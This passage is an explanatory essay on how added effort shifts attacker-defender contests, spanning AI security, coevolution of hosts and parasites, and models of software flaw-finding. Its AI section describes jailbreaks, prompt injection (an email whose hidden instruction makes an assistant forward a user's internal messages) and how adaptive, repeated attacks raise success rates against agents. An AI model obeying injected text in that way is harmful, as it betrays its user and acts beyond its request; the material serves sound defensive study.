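# Whether More Optimization Pressure Favors Attackers or Defenders in AI Arms Races

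## What the question asks and how an advantage is measured

An arms race is a contest in which two opponents keep improving in response to each other. In security, the attacker needs a way through the defenses, and the defender must prevent the attack or survive it. Both search for better methods, and optimization pressure is the amount of effort they put into that search, such as compute (the amount of calculation a computer performs), attempts, or working hours. Evolution also produces arms races, in which the supply of mutations and the strength of natural selection take the place of deliberate effort.

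Artificial intelligence makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for security holes in software. A company can run a model on its software day and night, and someone who wants to break in can run one on the same software. It is not obvious which side gains more from the extra effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether successful attacks would become easier or harder if spending on cyberattacks and on cybersecurity both doubled. They noted that scholars of international security had not studied such questions well.

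### Attackers and defenders in three fields

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. A lytic phage multiplies inside the cell and then bursts it, releasing the next generation. A mutation in the bacterium can keep the phage out, and a mutation in the phage can let it back in. Biologists call the phage the parasite and the bacterium the host, and they call the repeated adaptation of each to the other coevolution. The two sides can evolve at different speeds. On horse chestnut leaves, a phage generation typically takes less than an hour and a bacterial generation less than a day (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015, *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*).

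In machine learning, the basic attack is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong although the right answer has not changed. Chatbots brought two more kinds of attack. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input a user gives the model to make it comply anyway. In a prompt injection, a third party places text in material the model reads, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The AI developer Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks an AI assistant to summarize the inbox, the assistant forwards the messages. A common defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, trains it on the attacks found, and repeats.

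In software, the attacker is an intruder and the defender is whoever maintains the program. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder make the program do something its owner does not allow. The maintainer fixes it with a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, but the patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Defenders in both software and machine learning also practice red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems, or having others do so, to find and fix weaknesses before a real attacker finds them.

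### Three meanings of "favors"

A claim that a contest favors the attacker may be about the level, meaning who is ahead at today's spending. It may also be about scaling, meaning who gains when both sides double their effort, or about the order of moves, since whoever acts last can respond to what the other side has done. Different sides can easily hold these advantages. For example, a chatbot might refuse 999 of every 1,000 attempted jailbreaks this year, even if jailbreakers gain each time both sides double their budgets.

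The confusion about how to measure an advantage is older than AI. Robert Jervis's 1978 article founded much of the theory of offense and defense in war. He described the balance in two ways, as the relative effectiveness of money spent on attack and on defense, and as the advantage of striking first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later proposed treating the first-strike advantage as a separate concept. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that separation and point out that the effectiveness of spending can change as spending grows.

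In AI security, the side that moves last usually has the advantage. A developer releases a model with its defenses in place, and attackers can then take their time studying them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The attack success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with attacks that testers had developed against that model. The increase came from the attackers going second and putting in the work, not from a larger model or a new category of spending on either side.

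### The offense-defense slope

The scaling question has a convenient measure. Let D be the defender's effort and A the attacker's, and let some function F(A, D) give the success an attacker can expect. Now fix a success rate, say 2%, and ask for the smallest A that reaches it as D grows. In many cases a power law is a reasonable description:

A = c × D^s

The exponent s is called the offense-defense slope because it is the slope of the straight line that the relation forms on a chart with logarithmic axes. The constant c sets the line's height. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) drew this chart for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, with adversarial training compute on the horizontal axis and attack compute on the vertical axis. At a slope of 1, the attack success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. Doubling both favors the attacker if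 the slope is below 1 and the defender if it is above 1.

| Defender multiplies effort by | Attacker must multiply by, if s = 0.5 | if s = 1 | if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

So if a defender spends 100 times more, the attacker must spend 10 times more when s = 0.5 and 1,000 times more when s = 1.5.

Because of the constant c, the slope can favor one side while the level still favors the other. If s = 0.5 and c = 1,000, an attacker needs a thousand units against a defender who spends one. Increasing both sides' spending together helps the attacker, but the attacker must still outspend the defender until D reaches a million units, where the two amounts are equal, and spending may never get that far. With s = 1.5 and c = 0.001, defense scales better, but the attacker can spend less than the defender until D reaches a million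 units.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a related quantity, the ratio D/A at which the attacker just reaches a given level of success. A larger ratio means an easier attack. Under the power law, this ratio equals D^(1−s)/c, which rises with D when s is below 1 and falls when s is above 1, so the two measures give the same direction. Older definitions obscured this dependence on D. In one that they quote from Sean Lynn-Jones, the balance is 3:1 if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million. Treating that ratio as fixed assumes that $6 million would just beat $2 million, and therefore that the slope s is 1.

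The level, c, also depends on how costs are counted. A developer pays for safety training once and it covers every user, whereas an attacker may have to pay again for each target, so the ratio of their costs changes with the number of targets counted. Adjusting costs by a constant factor changes c but not the slope, s. However, s is specific to a particular attack, defense and chosen success rate, and it may change as spending increases. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so the spending that closes the last gap buys far more protection than the spending before it.

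The whole line can also move. Howe and colleagues measured slopes below 1 at every model size they tried, but larger models shifted the line in the defender's favor. A defender who can raise c by other means, such as a bigger model or a better design, may still have the advantage despite a poor slope.

### Why success per attempt is not enough

Tests of AI systems usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets attempted, in which the attack achieves its stated goal. A rate of 0.1% per attempt sounds like a win for the defender. Attackers, however, can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

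1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 9.5% chance, a thousand give about 63%, and three thousand give 95%.

When p is small, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes. If a defender cuts p to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This connects the formula to the slope s. If defensive effort D makes p proportional to 1/D^s, and every attempt takes the same resources, then the resources the attacker needs for any given chance of success grow as D^s.

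How much this matters depends on the harm. Fraud losses add up over many cases, so halving p roughly halves them. But when a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a danger that Howe and colleagues mention for future models, one success may be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose attackers around the world make so many attempts that ten would be expected to succeed. Halving p lowers the chance of at least one success only from 99.995% to 99.3%. To get it under 1%, the defender has to cut p about a thousandfold. The alternatives are to limit the number of attempts or make sure that one success isn't enough for a catastrophe.

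A run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. After 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed against one system, the software developer Willison (2026) still advised against deploying anything in which such an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. Even if attackers don't improve, zero successes in 6,000 independent tries are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

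### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts often violate the formula's assumption that each one has the same independent chance of success. In the CAISI experiments, testers tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance on every attempt, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. Anthropic reported a similar gap in September 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5.1. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the company's extra detectors for injected text, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in all 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 31. With the detectors on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded in 18 scenarios, compared with the roughly 39 that the formula predicts.

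The most likely explanation is that targets differ. Some are broken on the first attempt and others almost never, so the average p describes few of them well. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows how this affects repeated sampling from language models. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. Averaged over many problems, it shrinks far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because there is a tail of very hard problems.

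Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. They assume that each harmful request has its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that an attacker breaks within N attempts is then approximately

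1 − C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. A small α means many stubborn targets and slow progress. In one simulation they set α = 0.4 and β = 4, which implies an average success of 9.1% per attempt. Two hundred attempts would then break about 80% of targets, or 32 out of 40, and another two hundred would add only about five percentage points. They did not choose those values to fit Anthropic's test, so the closeness to 31 is partly luck, but it does show that differences between targets are large enough to account for such a gap.

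Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a crude method that varies the surface form of the request did worse than a more elaborate attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A defender who tests each attack once may therefore prepare for the one that is less effective over repeated attempts.

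Attempts can also depart from independence for reasons that have little to do with the mix of targets. An attacker who learns from each refusal makes better attempts over time, so the formula understates the danger. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also raise the chance of detection, and a ban stops the attacker from making more. Shared weaknesses matter most where the stakes are high. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, all handled by copies of the same model, the result is closer to one trial than to a thousand. At least one success is then less likely than the formula suggests, but if the email works at all, it may work in nearly every inbox on the same day.

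### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single field has measured level, slope and order of moves together. Evolutionary theory and mathematical models of security predict when one side should gain, but the predictions are only as reliable as their assumptions. Experimenters can test such predictions by coevolving bacteria and phages in the laboratory, where they can change how fast one side adapts and watch many generations. To find out which side is ahead, biologists use the time-shift assay, which Penczykowski and colleagues describe as exposing hosts from one point in time to parasites from another, often using frozen samples. Simulated arms races between computer programs allow the same comparison with a complete record of every generation, but the simulated world is much simpler than the real one.

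Scaling experiments on machine-learning models come closest to measuring the slope because they vary attack and defense compute separately, but so far they cover a few attacks and mostly one defense. Tests in which attackers adapt show how much of a defense's apparent strength comes from having been tested only against old attacks. Red-teaming competitions add human ingenuity. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, values this because real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defenses. The competitions mainly measure the level for the people who took part and the time they had.

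Records from deployed systems describe real attackers, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret because the amount of harm depends on how many people try as well as on how easy it is to succeed. The LessWrong forum post *thoughts on the offense defense balance rarely changes* argues on these grounds that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, in response to a long-run graph of war deaths that some readers had taken as a sign of stability. Breach counts have the same problem, since a year with few recorded breaches may mean that defenses improved or that few capable attackers tried.

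## Evolutionary theory of unequal arms races, and its tests in wild populations

Two evolving opponents can differ in how strongly selection favors improvements and in how often mutation or migration supplies them. The classic theories of unequal arms races mostly deal with one of these differences.

### Unequal stakes

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Dawkins and Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle as one reason a side might have an advantage. They took it from a fable of Aesop's, in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for a meal. A rabbit that loses the chase will never breed again, but a fox that loses may still raise cubs. Slowness therefore reduces the number of offspring more for rabbits than for foxes, so selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits, and prey should stay ahead.

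In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins described an effect that works the other way, the rare-enemy principle. If rabbits greatly outnumber foxes, most rabbits rarely meet a fox and die of other causes. A defense against foxes does little for the average rabbit, but every fox depends on catching rabbits. A small company is in a similar position if it expects one serious break-in a decade and faces criminals who break into companies full-time, except that it can buy defenses that others have developed.

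Which effect is stronger? McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both into one model. There are N₁ prey and N₂ predators. Each predator makes a attacks per unit of time, and a share p of attacks kill. Predators therefore kill an individual prey animal at the rate a × p × N₂/N₁, and other causes kill it at the rate m₁. A predator dies of other causes at the rate m₂ and of hunger at the rate b/(a × p), where b measures how badly missed meals shorten its life. The strength of selection on each side is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p in its favor. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

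b < (a × p)² × (N₂/N₁) × (m₂/m₁)

Suppose each predator makes one attack per unit of time, half of all attacks succeed, both background death rates are 1 and b is 0.1. With equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is twice as strong on the prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts. Selection is equally strong on both sides at 2.5 prey per predator, and 3.5 times as strong on the predators at ten prey per predator. The life-dinner principle holds only when other things are equal, which they seldom are, since prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot. If predation and hunger were the only causes of death, selection would be equally strong on both sides, whatever the value of b.

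In a second model, running speed evolves in both species, and the faster animal wins each chase. A small gain in speed changes the outcome most when the two species are evenly matched. Once the average predator is three standard deviations faster than the average prey, about 98% of attacks succeed, and a slight gain in speed improves a prey animal's chance of escape only about a tenth as much as it would in an even contest. Prey that fall far behind can therefore stay behind. Predators don't get stuck in the same way, because those that nearly always fail starve, which makes selection on them intense. In the simulations, predators sometimes evolved to succeed in almost every attack, but prey never evolved to escape almost every one.

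McLean and colleagues also list older objections to the life-dinner principle. Strong selection can use up the inherited variation it acts on. Better defenses make predators fail more often, but they can also let prey become more numerous, which gives predators more to chase. Some biologists cite the low success rates of real predators as support for the principle, but Humphreys and Ruxton showed that predators would also fail often if they broke off attacks to avoid injury. Studies of food webs typically find that traits for catching food evolve faster than traits for avoiding capture, the opposite of what the principle predicts.

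For parasites the stakes are usually reversed. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* explains that a parasite that loses to its host generally dies, while a host that loses generally suffers only some loss of fitness. On this reasoning the attacker should evolve faster. With lytic phages both sides risk death, because a successful infection kills the cell and a phage that never infects leaves no descendants. The life-dinner principle therefore favors whichever side has more to lose, whether attacker or defender.

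### The supply of new variants

Even strong selection cannot adapt a population until a useful variant appears. Evolutionary potential is the speed at which a population can produce useful variants, and its simplest component is the mutation supply. In a population of N individuals, each with a probability μ of carrying a new and useful mutation, about N × μ such mutations appear per generation. With a shorter generation time, more of them appear per day. The example below uses invented numbers to show how quickly differences in these factors multiply.

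| | Parasite | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Population size, N | 100 million | 1 million |
| Useful mutations per birth, μ | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Useful mutations per generation, N × μ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Generation time | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Useful mutations per day | 24 | 0.01 |

The parasite gets 24 chances a day and the host gets one every hundred days, a 2,400-fold difference. This calculation is weak because it assumes that μ is the same for both. Many mutations let a bacterium shut out a phage, often by losing or altering the molecule to which the phage attaches. The phage then needs one of the rarer mutations that let it attach again. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) explains that this asymmetry may account for many bacterial victories in the laboratory. If 2,400 times as many mutations helped the host as helped the parasite, that would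 offset the host's smaller population and slower breeding.

A side with a smaller supply of useful mutations can keep up if its stakes are higher, so that each mutation brings a larger benefit. Most useful mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare, but those with larger benefits are more likely to survive. In a standard simple model, a mutation that raises reproduction by 1% has about a 2% chance of surviving this stage, and one that raises it by 10% has about an 18% chance.

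Some parasites breed faster than their hosts, and others breed more slowly. The three wild systems that Penczykowski and colleagues compare include examples of both. A powdery mildew that infects ribwort plantain in Finnish meadows takes 7 to 12 days per generation, against about three months for the plant. But a yeast that infects the water flea *Daphnia dentifera* needs 10 to 20 days, while the flea can produce a new generation in a week. In simulations by McLean and colleagues, the species with the longer generation time could still end up ahead.

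Migration is another source of variants, some of which may have already undergone selection elsewhere. Sylvain Gandon predicted that the opponent that migrates more should be ahead in the arms race. If parasites move between many host populations while the hosts stay put, a useful parasite variant that arises in one population can spread to the others, but each host population has to wait for its own mutations.

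### Escalation or cycles

Even a large and steady supply of improvements may bring no lasting gain. The best-known version of this idea came from the paleontologist Leigh Van Valen in 1973, in a paper that several journals had rejected and that appeared in one Van Valen founded. For many groups of fossil organisms, Van Valen plotted the logarithm of the number of survivors against age and got roughly straight lines. As Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, explains, a straight line means exponential decay,

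N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

with a constant extinction rate λ. A species that had already existed for ten million years was about as likely to die out in the next million as a new one. If species become better adapted over time, that is surprising.

Van Valen's explanation was that the other species keep adapting too, so each one's surroundings keep getting worse. This is the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010) stresses that, on Van Valen's account, species could improve and still be no safer. For the same reason, a steady success rate for attackers is weak evidence of how much effort either side is making, because both may be improving very fast or not at all.

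The fossil evidence is mixed. According to Solé, paleontologists soon questioned the law of constant extinction, although it seems to fit some well-preserved groups. A rival model, the Court Jester, holds that unpredictable changes in the physical environment matter most over long periods. Nautilus reports that University of Zurich researchers more recently modeled data from 20,000 shark and ray fossils and rejected the law for those animals. Even a constant extinction rate would not show who was winning a particular contest, or what would happen if both opponents adapted twice as fast.

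Whether improvements accumulate depends partly on the genetics of infection. Biologists use two simple models for this. In the gene-for-gene model, which grew out of work on flax and a fungus called flax rust, a host's resistance gene lets it recognize one particular parasite molecule. A parasite that has changed or lost the molecule gets in anyway. (Plant biologists call such a parasite virulent.)

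| Gene-for-gene | Ordinary parasite | Virulent parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Host without the resistance gene | infects | infects |
| Host with the resistance gene | blocked | infects |

The virulent parasite can infect every host the ordinary one can, plus others, and the resistant host can likewise block every parasite the other host can, plus others. So each side has a type that is better, apart from any fitness penalty. Once virulent parasites have spread, the first resistance gene is useless, and a second one that recognizes a different molecule becomes valuable. Parasites that evade both then spread. Over many rounds, resistance and infectivity both get broader, a pattern biologists call arms-race dynamics.

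The matching-alleles model assumes that a parasite must match its host closely enough for the host's defenses to mistake it for part of the host's body.

| Matching alleles | Parasite 1 | Parasite 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | infects | blocked |
| Host 2 | blocked | infects |

Here no type is best overall. If 90% of hosts are type 1, parasite 1 can infect 90% of the population and parasite 2 only 10%, so parasite 1 spreads. The rare host 2 then has an advantage until it becomes common, when parasite 2 takes over. The same types keep returning, which biologists call fluctuating selection or, confusingly, Red Queen dynamics. A parasite that adapts faster catches up with the common host sooner but gains no permanent lead.

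These are extreme cases, and real systems can fall between them. For phages, Dennehy judges that the evidence mostly favors the gene-for-gene model. Flores and colleagues' meta-analysis of 37 experimental studies found a nested pattern, in which the bacteria a specialized phage could infect tended to be a subset of those a more versatile phage could infect. The gene-for-gene table is nested in this way, unlike the matching-alleles table.

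### What stops escalation

The gene-for-gene race usually stops before any host can block every parasite or any parasite can infect every host, because resistance and infectivity have drawbacks, such as slower reproduction. Suppose a resistance mutation slows a bacterium's reproduction by 2%. It spreads as long as phages kill more than 2% of the susceptible cells in each generation. But as resistant cells take over, phages have fewer cells to infect and become scarce. When they kill fewer than 2%, susceptible cells outgrow the resistant ones and return. These drawbacks can turn an escalating race into a cycle, or halt it at the point where another defense would do the host more harm than good.

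Such trade-offs are common, though they can be hard to see. Dennehy describes a plant bacterium, *Pseudomonas phaseolicola*, that becomes resistant to one phage by losing its pili, the hair-like structures to which the phage attaches. This does the bacterium no measurable harm in a laboratory flask, but it is probably very harmful on a plant, where the bacterium uses its pili to hold on to leaves. An experimenter who studied the bacterium only in flasks would overestimate how far resistance could evolve in nature.

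### Newts and garter snakes

Rough-skinned newts and their relatives on the Pacific coast of North America carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve and muscle signals. One newt can contain enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Common garter snakes still eat them, because many of these snakes have evolved resistant muscles. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts and snakes at 28 places from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and used earlier tests of how much different doses slowed the crawling of 2,449 snakes. From these they calculated how a typical local snake would fare after eating a local newt.

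They counted a place as mismatched if eating a local newt would leave a snake with more than 85% of its normal speed, so that the toxin made no difference, or less than 15%, so that the snake was helpless. Ten of the 28 places (36%) were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. The life-dinner principle predicts the opposite, but newts are unusual prey. A predator that fails usually loses only a meal, but a snake that swallows the wrong newt may die. Hanifin and colleagues suggest that deadly prey may reverse the usual inequality in selection.

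The supply of mutations may also matter. At Willow Creek in California, one of the mismatched sites, the snakes' extreme resistance comes from a single amino acid substitution in a muscle protein. A change that simple can spread quickly and, in one step, make the snakes too resistant for the local newts' toxin to protect them. Slightly more toxic newts then survive no better than their neighbors, so predation by these snakes no longer selects for higher toxicity. Newts elsewhere are more toxic, so the Willow Creek newts don't seem to have reached a physiological limit.

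The ten-to-nothing result is weaker evidence than it seems. At six of the ten sites, the newts have almost no toxin and the snakes have only the slight resistance they inherited from ancestors that never ate such prey, so these populations appear never to have been in an arms race. That leaves four sites out of 28 where snakes seem to have won. Because the snake populations at those four sites are related, Hanifin and colleagues think snakes escaped the arms race only once or perhaps twice. One or two cases can't establish that predators generally win, even against poisonous prey.

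Matching traits are also hard to interpret, because coevolution and one-sided adaptation can produce much the same geographic pattern. Toxicity and resistance were closely correlated across the 28 places (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), as would be expected if newts and snakes were adapting to each other. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure*, found a similar match along a line of sites, but the pattern also closely followed the genetic structure of the newt populations. Newt toxicity may therefore partly reflect how newts spread and which populations interbreed, with snakes adapting to whatever newts live nearby.

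### Parasites at home and phages on leaves

Researchers also test for local adaptation by exposing hosts from several places to parasites from the same place and from elsewhere. If parasites infect local hosts better than foreign ones, they have adapted to the hosts around them. If they infect local hosts less well, the hosts are probably ahead in the arms race.

Penczykowski and colleagues cite two comparisons of many such studies, one by Greischar and Koskella and the other by Hoeksema and Forde. In both, parasites that disperse more widely than their hosts tend to be better adapted to them, as Gandon predicted. The reverse occurs in pipefish, which move between populations more than the bacteria that infect them and have innate immunity adapted to their local bacteria. These patterns are some of the best field evidence that the supply of variants affects which side is ahead. But a parasite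 that travels far may also have a larger population or breed faster, and it is hard to determine from a comparison between species which difference caused the better adaptation.

Biologists can collect bacteria and phages from horse chestnut leaves repeatedly in one season and freeze them, which allows comparisons across time as well as space. The share of bacteria that phages could infect varied from under 10% to nearly 40% between trees. It also changed over the season, with an average peak of 35% in July. In a 2015 study, Koskella and Parr ran a time-shift assay on the bacteria, using phages from the same or an earlier part of the season. According to the summary in *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution* (Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado, 2026), bacteria resisted phages from the past better than contemporary ones. Bacteria from later in the season also resisted a given set of phages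 better than bacteria from the same time as those phages did. Both results held whether the phages came from the same tree or another.

An arms race would produce this pattern over a few months. Bacteria became more resistant to the phages they had already met, and contemporary phages had regained some of their ability to infect them. Resistance to phages from other trees also suggests a broad defense, closer to the gene-for-gene model than to exact matching. But a few months is too short to show whether resistance keeps broadening year after year or narrows again over the winter.

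Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado doubt that phages are normally in continuous arms races. They collect cases of phages that have hardly changed, including one from human feces about 1,300 years old whose genome is 97.7% identical to that of phages in people's guts today. They think many phages and bacteria coexist in a stable mixture, and that rich, well-stirred laboratory cultures exaggerate the speed of coevolution. The ancient phage is a reason not to assume that every parasite is in an arms race, but a similar genome does not rule one out. In a genome of 50,000 letters, a 2.3% difference is 1,150 letters, and as they acknowledge, a single mutation can sometimes change which bacteria a phage infects.

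A more basic problem with the horse chestnut data is that temperature, rainfall, the tree's defenses and competition among bacteria all change between May and September. Bacteria collected in September might resist July's phages because they evolved under attack, because tougher species replaced the earlier ones, or because some trait that helps in cooler weather also keeps phages out. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need matching leaves with the same bacteria and no phages, and nobody can keep phages off a tree all summer. Phages also differ from bacteria in population size, generation time, genome size and ability to spread, so a researcher cannot tell from the outcome on a leaf how much any one of these differences matters. In the laboratory, Morgan and colleagues could change the migration rate by itself.

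## Mathematical models of finding flaws, fixing them and making learned models robust

In a mathematical model, a researcher can raise both sides' effort and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do in the wild. Which side benefits depends on the model's assumptions about flaws, especially how many there are and how hard each one is to find.

### One flaw against nearly all of them

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined two people testing the same software, which has a million flaws that each take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who protects the British Army's computers, can do ten million hours of testing a year because he has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments.

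Paddy finds about one flaw in a year. Brian finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance he has missed Paddy's. (Anderson printed 100,000 and 10%, ten times what these inputs give.) After ten years Paddy has about ten flaws, and Brian still doesn't know about nine of them. Brian puts in 10,000 times as much effort as Paddy and still loses, because he has to find nearly all the flaws to stop an attacker who can use any one of them.

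Anderson concluded that "attack is simply easier than defense." Even if only 1% of the flaws matter for security, Paddy, the attacker, needs a hundred volunteers, still far fewer resources than Brian, the defender, would need. But this argument only shows who has the advantage at given budgets, not who gains when both budgets grow.

### Raising both efforts together

Suppose that better tools multiply both sides' search by k. The attacker now finds about k flaws. The defender searches for k × 10^7 hours, and each flaw turns up once per 10^9 hours, so the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw is e^(−k/100). The number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is therefore about

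k × e^(−k/100)

| Both efforts multiplied by | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of flaws the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

The first hundredfold increase in search effort helps the attacker a lot, but the next tenfold increase leaves the attacker with almost nothing. When both sides have found only a tiny share of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly everything the attacker finds is usable. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, extra searching by the attacker mostly turns up flaws the defender has already fixed.

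The offense-defense slope changes in the same way. To keep one usable flaw, the attacker's hours must grow in proportion to e^(D/10^9), where D is the defender's hours. The slope is then D/10^9, which is 0.01 at k = 1, 1 at k = 100 and 10 at k = 1,000. The turning point, where the slope reaches 1, depends only on the defender's hours. A small project whose maintainers search similar software for 10,000 hours would need a 100,000-fold increase to reach it. Even against Brian, Paddy has more than one usable flaw until k is about 650.

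### Offensive-then-defensive scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their own software model concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. They measure each side's effort by the number of flaws it is expected to find. With N flaws in total, and A and D no larger than N, the attacker ends up with

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. If there are ten flaws and both sides make the same effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. The decline is more complete than in the table above because these searchers never waste time finding the same flaw twice.

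The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so more searching by everyone would strongly favor attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching favors attackers when effort is low, as Rescorla argued, but favors defenders when effort is high.

They found the same pattern in a model of an invasion across a border with ten crossing points. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there, and neither side can fit more than one unit of force at a point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With one unit each, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, none get through,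 because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker would have to fit more than one unit at a point to beat it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think something like this happened in 1940. France's fortified Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

They list four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

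- A defender who fully covers a point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at some point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor hits its target with probability P, and each missile that gets past them hits the ship with probability Q, then A missiles against D interceptors produce on average

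Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

hits. With P = 0.7, Q = 1 and two interceptors per missile, 9% of missiles get through. That means 0.9 hits from ten missiles and nine from a hundred, so raising both sides' numbers always helps the attacker. To escape this, the ship would have to fill the sky with interceptors, and they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance of reaching full coverage, since they can hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn.

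### New code and slow repair

Software usually changes before a defender can finish searching it for flaws. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), Anderson expected newly added code to be the main influence on a program's reliability, and expected programs to become less dependable as code was added faster.

To include this in the worked model, suppose that code lasts five years on average before someone replaces it, new code brings enough flaws to keep the total at a million, and both sides search every year. The table compares the original model's result with the long-run number of flaws the attacker can use under these assumptions, first with instant repairs and then with five-week repairs.

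| Both efforts multiplied by | Fixed code | New code, instant repair | New code, five-week repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 37 | 14 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 12 |

When programmers keep adding new code and repair is instant, more effort still helps the attacker first and the defender later. The turning point is k = 20, where the defender takes about as long to find the average flaw as the code lasts. Beyond that, the attacker's supply falls only in proportion to 1/k, and the defender never finds all the flaws. If programmers also write code k times as fast, and it still lasts five years, the supply rises toward 2,000 instead. Tools that speed up programming as much as searching could therefore cancel the defender's gain.

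Faster search by the defender shortens the time a flaw goes unnoticed, but repair still takes five weeks, and a faster attacker is more likely to find the flaw during that time. Above about k = 1,400, more search on both sides therefore helps the attacker again, unless the defender also speeds up repairs.

Repairs can be slow for good reasons. Anderson notes that a patch can stop a critical system from working, so a customer may wait before installing it, and that vendors have to pay for testing and distribution. By one account, IBM fixed a flaw in its mainframe operating systems only the eighth time customers reported it. In 2005, most attacks over networks used flaws for which a patch already existed. The table is biased toward the defender here because it leaves out anything attackers learn from a published patch.

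### When some flaws are much harder to find

So far every flaw has been equally hard to find. Real flaws vary enormously, and this changes the answer. If flaw i turns up at a rate E_i per hour of testing, it survives t hours with probability e^(−E_i × t). Testing removes the easy flaws first and leaves the hard ones. Anderson's 2005 paper shows that, under standard assumptions, the rate at which further testing finds flaws then falls roughly as

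K / t

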